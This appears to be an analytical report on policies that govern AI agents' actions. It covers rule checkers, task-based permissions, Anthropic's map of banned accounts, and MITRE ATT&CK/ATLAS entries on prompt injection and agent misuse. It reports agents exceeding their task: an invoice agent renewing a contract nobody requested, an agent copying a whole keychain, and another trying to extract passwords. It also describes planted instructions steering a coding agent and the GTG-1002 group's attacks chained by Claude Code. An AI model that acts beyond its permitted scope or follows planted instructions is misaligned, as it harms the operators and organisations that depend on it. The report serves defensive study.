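*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) reports measurements for a policy made mostly of explicit rules. The program it describes checks each tool call against 170 rules and returns allow, warn, block or review. The rules cover actions such as deleting system files, reading stored cloud passwords, and making a file writable by everyone. Before applying them, the program rewrites disguised commands in plainer form. For some dangerous actions, it also suggests a safer alternative, such as narrower file permissions.

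Yang tested the rules on 630 actions, of which 188 were harmless, 98 called for a warning, and 344 were dangerous enough to block. The program wrongly flagged 2.1 per cent of the harmless actions (consistent with 4 actions) and failed to block 6.4 per cent of the dangerous ones (consistent with 22). A check took about two milliseconds.

Yang had added rules after seeing which of these actions the program missed, so it would probably score lower on new actions. The paper also gives overall accuracy on this set as both 96.7 and 95.4 per cent.

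Yang also gave the same actions to DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, and briefly instructed it to judge their safety. It failed to block only 1.7 per cent of the dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 3.2 per cent of the harmless ones. By these figures, the model missed fewer dangerous actions than AgentTrust's rules, even though the rules had been adjusted to the test. This contradicts Yang's statement that AgentTrust did better on every measure. The rules' clearest advantage was speed, because the model took more than a second per action. When the program used both the rules and the model and took the stricter answer, it failed to block 0.3 per cent of the dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of the harmless ones.

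Of the three designs, AgentTrust is also the most closely connected to ATT&CK. Besides the single-action rules, it looks for seven sequences of actions that Yang describes as ATT&CK-style. One is reading a sensitive file, encoding it and sending it out. The others cover gathering passwords, keeping access, gaining higher rights, tampering with software packages, opening a remote shell, and destroying data.

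Turning the sequences off changed neither the accuracy nor the rate of missed attacks. Yang says this is because the tests judged each action separately and cleared the history in between, so no sequence could form. The result therefore doesn't show whether patterns from the catalogue would help an agent policy. A fair test would need multi-step attacks and legitimate work that follows the same steps.

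### What a mouse click shows

All three designs have more information to check when an agent uses commands. A command names a program and often a file or an address, so a rule on tool calls can match the text while a probe in the operating system monitors the effects. When an agent works from screenshots, the tool call may contain only a click at a certain position.

Some desktop agents' actions are easier to interpret. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* that some agents use accessibility interfaces, which describe buttons and text fields to software such as screen readers. A check on such an agent's calls could show that it is about to press a button labelled "Send". If the calls gave only coordinates, the check would also need the screenshot and some way to interpret it.

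AgentSentinel can recognise some clicks by their effects. In one case Hu and colleagues describe, the agent had to view a web page, so it clicked the browser's icon. The coordinates did not show what the click did, but the probes recorded that the browser had started, which fitted the task.

Typing caused more trouble in another case, where the agent had to change a folder's owner. It opened a terminal window and typed the command in two parts. The first part named a different folder from the one in the task, and AgentSentinel flagged it as suspicious. Hu and colleagues suggest showing the auditor the agent's planned next actions. They give no separate detection rate for work done by mouse and keyboard.

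Some clicks would leave almost no trace in the operating system. If the agent presses "Send" in a webmail page that is already open, the browser may reuse an existing connection without starting a program or opening a file. Errico notes that a check at this level also cannot read encrypted traffic, so it would not reveal who received the message or what was in it.

AARM's example policies assume tools with named operations. A rule about outside recipients can match a call to an email tool, but it would not match a click that sends the same message through a browser. Code inside the agent's program is the most promising of the four places to check an action, because it can access the conversation and the model's reasoning.

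AgentTrust has no category for mouse clicks. By default it allows any action that matches no rule or risk pattern, so it would presumably allow a bare click. An organisation could make review the default instead, but it would then have to review nearly every click.

### Forbidding actions or permitting a task

A list of forbidden actions doesn't block harmful actions that its writers forgot to include. The alternative is to permit only the actions a task needs and block everything else, including actions nobody anticipated. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends this alternative and gives an example that shows why a list of attacker techniques would not be enough.

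A company's invoice-processing agent notices that the subscription for a document-signing service is about to run out, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, but the renewal commits the company to a new contract that nobody asked the agent to make. No sensible list of forbidden actions would include paying an approved vendor, and the renewal involves no attacker technique. A policy limited to the task would let the agent pay approved invoices and require a person's approval for anything else.

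OpenAI's second example is closer to the cases from Sophos and Elastic. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private project. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and propose a change, but it may not deploy it. The project contains planted instructions to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. Even if the agent follows them, the project's controls should block both actions, and a person still has to accept the proposed change.

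These limits apply to results more than to methods. Nobody could list in advance every command a coding agent might need, but its operator can say which project it may change, which sites it may contact, and who has to approve the result. OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the thing it protects. For instance, a spending limit in the payment system works whether the agent pays by command or by clicking a button, which avoids much of the difficulty with screen-based agents.

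Task-based permission also has drawbacks. Somebody has to work out what each task needs, which is hard when the request is as vague as "tidy up this server". The agent stops or keeps asking for more access if they permit too little, and the limits offer little protection if they permit too much. When a legitimate task needs more access than its limits allow, OpenAI recommends pausing for a decision and granting any extra access only for a short time, but it reports no measurements of how often tasks would exceed their limits.

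The closest measurement comes from Davidovich and colleagues, whose stricter policy somewhat lowered the agents' success rate. That policy set the same limits for every task, as Microsoft's blocking rules do for human users, so limits fitted to each task might lower the success rate less, though fitting them would take more work.

The two approaches can also support each other, as in AARM. AARM refuses an action in its context-dependent allow class unless the request justifies it, and its forbidden class still applies if somebody has set a task's limits too broadly. The forbidden list can then be short, because it doesn't have to cover everything that might go wrong.

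OpenAI instead suggests using ATT&CK and ATLAS to test whether planted text or a failed component could lead an agent to do something serious. For the coding agent, a tester could start from the catalogue's entry on attacks through software suppliers, plant an instruction to install an unapproved package, and check whether the project's controls block the installation.

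## Anthropic's map of 832 banned accounts, and what the catalogue has no entry for

To test or forbid the most important techniques, an operator first has to know which ones people get AI systems to help with. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, can see this in its records. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity.

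The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched the techniques in the summaries to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, which covered 482 different techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics then in the enterprise catalogue. The enterprise part of version 18 contained 691 techniques and sub-techniques, so the accounts used at most 70 per cent of it, because some of the 482 come from the mobile part. AdvCLI's tasks cover only 77.

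### How Anthropic chose the accounts

Automated safeguards and the company's investigators found the accounts. Anthropic banned others for malicious cyber activity in the same year, but the study includes only those with enough recorded detail to match to the catalogue. It therefore probably under-represents brief or unclear misuse, and it omits attackers whom Anthropic never noticed.

Every observation fitted an ATT&CK entry, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had started from accounts whose activity they could map. An account that did something the catalogue cannot describe was less likely to be in the study.

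The study also has no comparison group of ordinary users. Someone writing a list of forbidden actions needs to know how many banned accounts used a technique and how many developers, administrators and security testers asked Claude for the same thing, but the study can show only the first number.

### A score that adds instead of multiplying

Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score has three parts: what is known about the person behind the account, how much the model contributed to the harm they wanted, and the observed or potential impact.

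Security teams traditionally multiply such factors, as in threat × vulnerability × impact, so the risk is zero if any factor is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed. Anthropic adds its three parts instead, to notice cases where one is absent or unknown.

Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a self-spreading attack program while experimenting with a coding agent. Suppose, for illustration, that each part of the score ran from 0 to 1, and that this user scored 0 for intent and 0.9 for each of the other two. Multiplying the parts would give 0, while adding them would give 1.8 out of 3. Multiplication would also give 0, and addition a positive score, for somebody who openly asks for malware and gets a working program but has no known victim yet.

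Because of this choice, the score measures how worried Anthropic thinks defenders should be and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The company is also scoring its own users and its product's contribution, from records that outsiders cannot inspect. It might have reason to play down the help its model gave, or to stress a danger that its safeguards are meant to address. The counts of techniques depend less on such judgements than the scores do.

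### What the banned accounts asked for

The table shows the four most common techniques and, for contrast, the Lateral Movement tactic. The examples of legitimate work are illustrations and do not come from the study.

| Technique or tactic | Share of accounts | Legitimate work that a ban could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Develop Capabilities | 69.0% | Writing a security test |
| Obfuscated Files or Information | 64.7% | Encoding a certificate |
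| Data from Local System | 55.9% | Reading the user's documents |
| Impair Defenses | 54.9% | Changing a firewall setting to fix a connection |
| Lateral Movement | 6.5% | Logging in to a server to update it |

Of the 574 accounts under Develop Capabilities, 560 were developing malware. Malware development is hard to catch with a rule about an agent's actions, because the agent mostly saves text to files, as it would for any other writing. The harm comes from what the code does, so a check on the request or the code is more likely to catch it.

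Most of this work was preparation. Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement, Exfiltration and Impact together made up only 8.7 per cent of the observations. Attacks on cloud services and on Active Directory, the Windows system that manages an organisation's accounts, were also less common than in ordinary intrusions. A forbidden list that followed these frequencies would concentrate on writing and disguising code and put destroying data near the bottom, which would be the wrong order for an operator worried mainly about an agent's mistakes.

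### Few techniques, high scores

In Anthropic's data, the number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score, accounting for about 7 per cent of the variation in scores. A limit on the number of techniques would therefore be a poor basis for software to stop an account or an agent. The median account used 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues remark that five years ago this breadth might have suggested a well-funded, experienced group.

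Technical skill was an equally weak guide. Skill is part of the score, so the researchers removed it from the score before comparing the two, and found a correlation of 0.28. Removing it also left the six highest-scoring accounts in the same order. Whether people used the chat interface, a coding agent or a direct connection to the model didn't matter either. Four in five used Claude Code, so using an agent was normal in this group.

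The kind of technique told the researchers more. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique marked high-risk accounts so clearly. Five techniques were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group:

- using remote services such as SSH, a standard way to log in to another machine
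- working through valid accounts
- extracting passwords from the operating system
- packing up collected data
- installing a web shell, a hidden program that lets an intruder control a web server

Some of this link may come from the scoring itself. Guru and colleagues say that lateral movement, password extraction and web shells carry the highest risk weight in their scoring, so using lateral movement would itself raise an account's score. Comparing the techniques with the damage each account eventually did would give stronger evidence, but Anthropic often cannot know what that damage was.

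Even if the result is accurate, it gives limited support to a ban on lateral movement. A ban would have affected 54 of the 832 accounts. It would also stop an agent from logging in to a second server to install an update, unless the operator had named that server as part of the job. The finding is more useful for deciding which actions to examine closely, since moving to another machine usually means that an attacker has gone from preparing an attack to carrying it out.

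The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues think more people are using AI inside networks they have already entered. Requests for help with finding accounts and automated data theft became somewhat more common. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Stronger models may explain another part, because the risk score includes the model's contribution and can rise even if people ask for the same things as before.

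### The attacker who scored 100

The account with the highest possible score belonged to a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that this group had used Claude Code to spy on governments and critical infrastructure in several countries. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* reports that the campaign targeted around 30 organisations and that Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

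GTG-1002 used 30 techniques under 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar profile, and several low-risk ones used more than 30 techniques. The group differed in how it connected them. It ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing, and gave it ordinary testing tools through MCP servers. Claude Code could run the tools, read the results and choose the next step, from studying a target to taking its data.

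ATT&CK version 18 has an identifier for each of those steps, but none for an AI agent that chains them together, changes its approach when something fails, or selects targets on its own. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to cover such behaviour with new categories that span the existing tactics, and say Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

Their case depends heavily on one attacker. Forrester also thinks the campaign was not quite autonomous, although it needed very little human effort. But a list of techniques clearly leaves something out if it makes this group look like dozens of less dangerous ones.

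Others see less need for new categories. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports on research in which AI made attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the methods defenders already face. Similarly, dbugs' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that MITRE's catalogue classifies behaviour rather than tools, and that the underlying actions stay the same when AI performs them. A rule against reading passwords from the logon process therefore applies to an agent as well as to a person.

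Both sides could be right, because an investigator and a rule writer need different things. An identifier for autonomous chaining would help an investigator describe what happened in a case like GTG-1002, but it would make a poor prohibition, since people use agents to chain steps without a person. Changing approach after a failure isn't a sign of harm either, as Codex's attempts to download Python showed.

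### Prohibited work and dual-use work

Anthropic's safeguards separate requests it blocks for everyone from requests it allows for some people. On its most capable models, software detects and blocks prohibited activity when the user asks for it. Guru and colleagues give developing ransomware and stealing data on a mass scale as examples. Both describe a harmful result and would span several ATT&CK techniques.

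People who work in cyber defence can keep using Anthropic's models for higher-risk dual-use work through its Cyber Verification Program. A security tester, for instance, might have good reason to ask for code that exploits a known flaw.

Verification adds information about who is asking, which the filters in the AdvCLI tests lacked, but it doesn't show whether a machine's owner has agreed to a test. A verified user's agent can also read planted instructions and end up working for the attacker under a trusted name.

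Anthropic uses the map of banned accounts mainly to decide what this system should look for. The company is extending its detection to techniques associated with high scores, and is developing signals for patterns that ATT&CK does not cover, such as long sequences of steps that an agent carries out alone. The study does not report how often the safeguards block legitimate requests, which cannot be measured from banned accounts. That figure would matter most to the defenders whom the verification scheme is supposed to help.

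### AI in ATT&CK versions 19 and 20

MITRE has begun to add entries about AI to ATT&CK. Those in version 19, released in April 2026, mostly concern people who use AI to prepare an attack. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* gives the text of the additions.

Query Public AI Services covers attackers who ask a chatbot or similar service to gather public information about a target, such as its staff, its suppliers or the technology it uses. Generate Content covers creating material to deceive people, such as fake job advertisements, phishing emails and imitated voices, and has separate sub-techniques for written and audio-visual material. It also applies when an attacker writes the material by hand or pays somebody else to, which fits MITRE's preference for classifying behaviour.

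Neither entry could serve as a prohibition, because ordinary sales research and emails differ from what they describe only in the intention to deceive.

Version 20, released in October, has two new techniques for attacking AI systems, Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection, which Rees lists under Execution in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*. Prompt injection means getting an AI model to follow an attacker's instructions, either by giving them to the model directly or by planting them in text it will read. The Japanese trade press article *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) reports that the release also covers data theft through AI agents.

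ATT&CK now covers planted text, which was previously left to ATLAS, so an operator who works only from ATT&CK will at least find the danger there. But prompt injection is something an attacker does to an agent, so a list of forbidden actions still has to include those the agent could then be tricked into taking.

### Agents in ATLAS

ATLAS covers agents in more detail. According to a copy of MITRE's list, the October 2025 update added techniques for finding out how an agent is set up, including which tools it has and what triggers it. Others cover taking passwords or keys from an agent's settings and sending data out by making the agent call a tool. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, says it worked with MITRE on the first 14 agent-focused entries.

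A project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, continued the additions. According to Cunningham and Dotter, the project had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies by the time this phase ended in April 2026. ATLAS also moved to monthly releases, so new methods can enter it sooner than ATT&CK, but anyone who bases a policy on ATLAS has to check for changes six times as often as with ATT&CK.

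Two of the entries deal directly with agents that can operate a computer. MITRE's *Local AI Agent* names computer-use agents and AI-driven browsers, and warns that an attacker who controls such an agent gets all the access it has. MITRE's *AI Agent* describes attackers who use an agent already on the victim's machine to receive and carry out their commands. The attackers can keep control of the agent by changing its settings or corrupting the information it uses.

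These entries help explain why an agent's access matters, but they are too broad to forbid, because an agent's legitimate user also controls it remotely and has it run commands. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, has not yet linked either entry to the kinds of files, programs or other objects that a defender could monitor.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) studied OpenClaw, the personal assistant for which Elastic has a separate rule. In February 2026, it mapped attack patterns involving OpenClaw to ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on. The study suggests a more selective use of the catalogue, in which an operator forbids only the chokepoints. Blocking one could stop several kinds of attack, so the list could be much shorter than one meant to cover the whole catalogue. The operator would still have to find out how much ordinary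 work depends on the same techniques.

### Can entries for AI misconduct rest on observed cases?

In nearly all of these entries, the agent is an attacker's tool or victim. Neither ATT&CK nor ATLAS yet has a clear place for an agent that does harm without an attacker, whether by mistake or in pursuit of a goal its operator did not give it. In 2026, Google DeepMind published an ATT&CK-style taxonomy of rogue AI behaviour as part of a security plan that, according to The Stack, relies largely on forecasts of future capabilities.

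ATT&CK has authority because it requires evidence of real attacks. A catalogue of AI misconduct could meet a similar standard for some behaviour. An agent in Fishbein's data copied a whole Mac keychain to get one token, and Cursor tried to extract passwords. Both incidents happened on computers in real use, with no known intruder.

Such cases would be harder to classify than to collect. ATT&CK groups techniques by the attacker's goal, which would suit these cases poorly because analysts often cannot tell what an agent was trying to achieve. Entries could instead describe what the agent did and how far it went beyond the task. For example, copying the whole keychain was excessive whatever the reason. Such descriptions would be easier to turn into rules than ones that depend on motive.

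Independent evidence would also be scarce. Many security companies investigate intrusions and can compare their findings, as they did after the SolarWinds attack, but Forrester says that only AI vendors can see enough of how attackers use their models. Companies that monitor endpoints can record an agent's actions on a customer's computer, though the conversation that explains them may be private. If most of the evidence of an agent's misconduct comes from the company that sells the agent, outsiders will want some way to check that company's account.

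MITRE has already accepted some evidence about AI from real incidents, such as the Mexican government breach, although a person directed that attack. There may be few public cases of an agent concealing its actions from its own operator, partly because when the concealment works, nobody knows to report it. A catalogue that waited for such cases would be least complete for the behaviour that is hardest to notice.

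To handle uneven evidence, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) grades techniques as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized in its July 2026 data. insidejob's *LLM Prompt Injection*, a copy of the ATLAS entry, defines Realized as observed in real attacks on AI systems. PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent* lists the entry on using an agent to receive an attacker's commands as Demonstrated.

The same grades would suit a catalogue of misconduct. Laboratory tests could support an entry before anyone had suffered the harm, and readers could still distinguish that entry from one based on an observed case. Such tests can show that an agent is capable of an action, but not how often it takes that action in normal use.

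The grade alone would not be enough to decide what to forbid, though, because an action that has only been demonstrated may be worth forbidding now if no legitimate task needs it.
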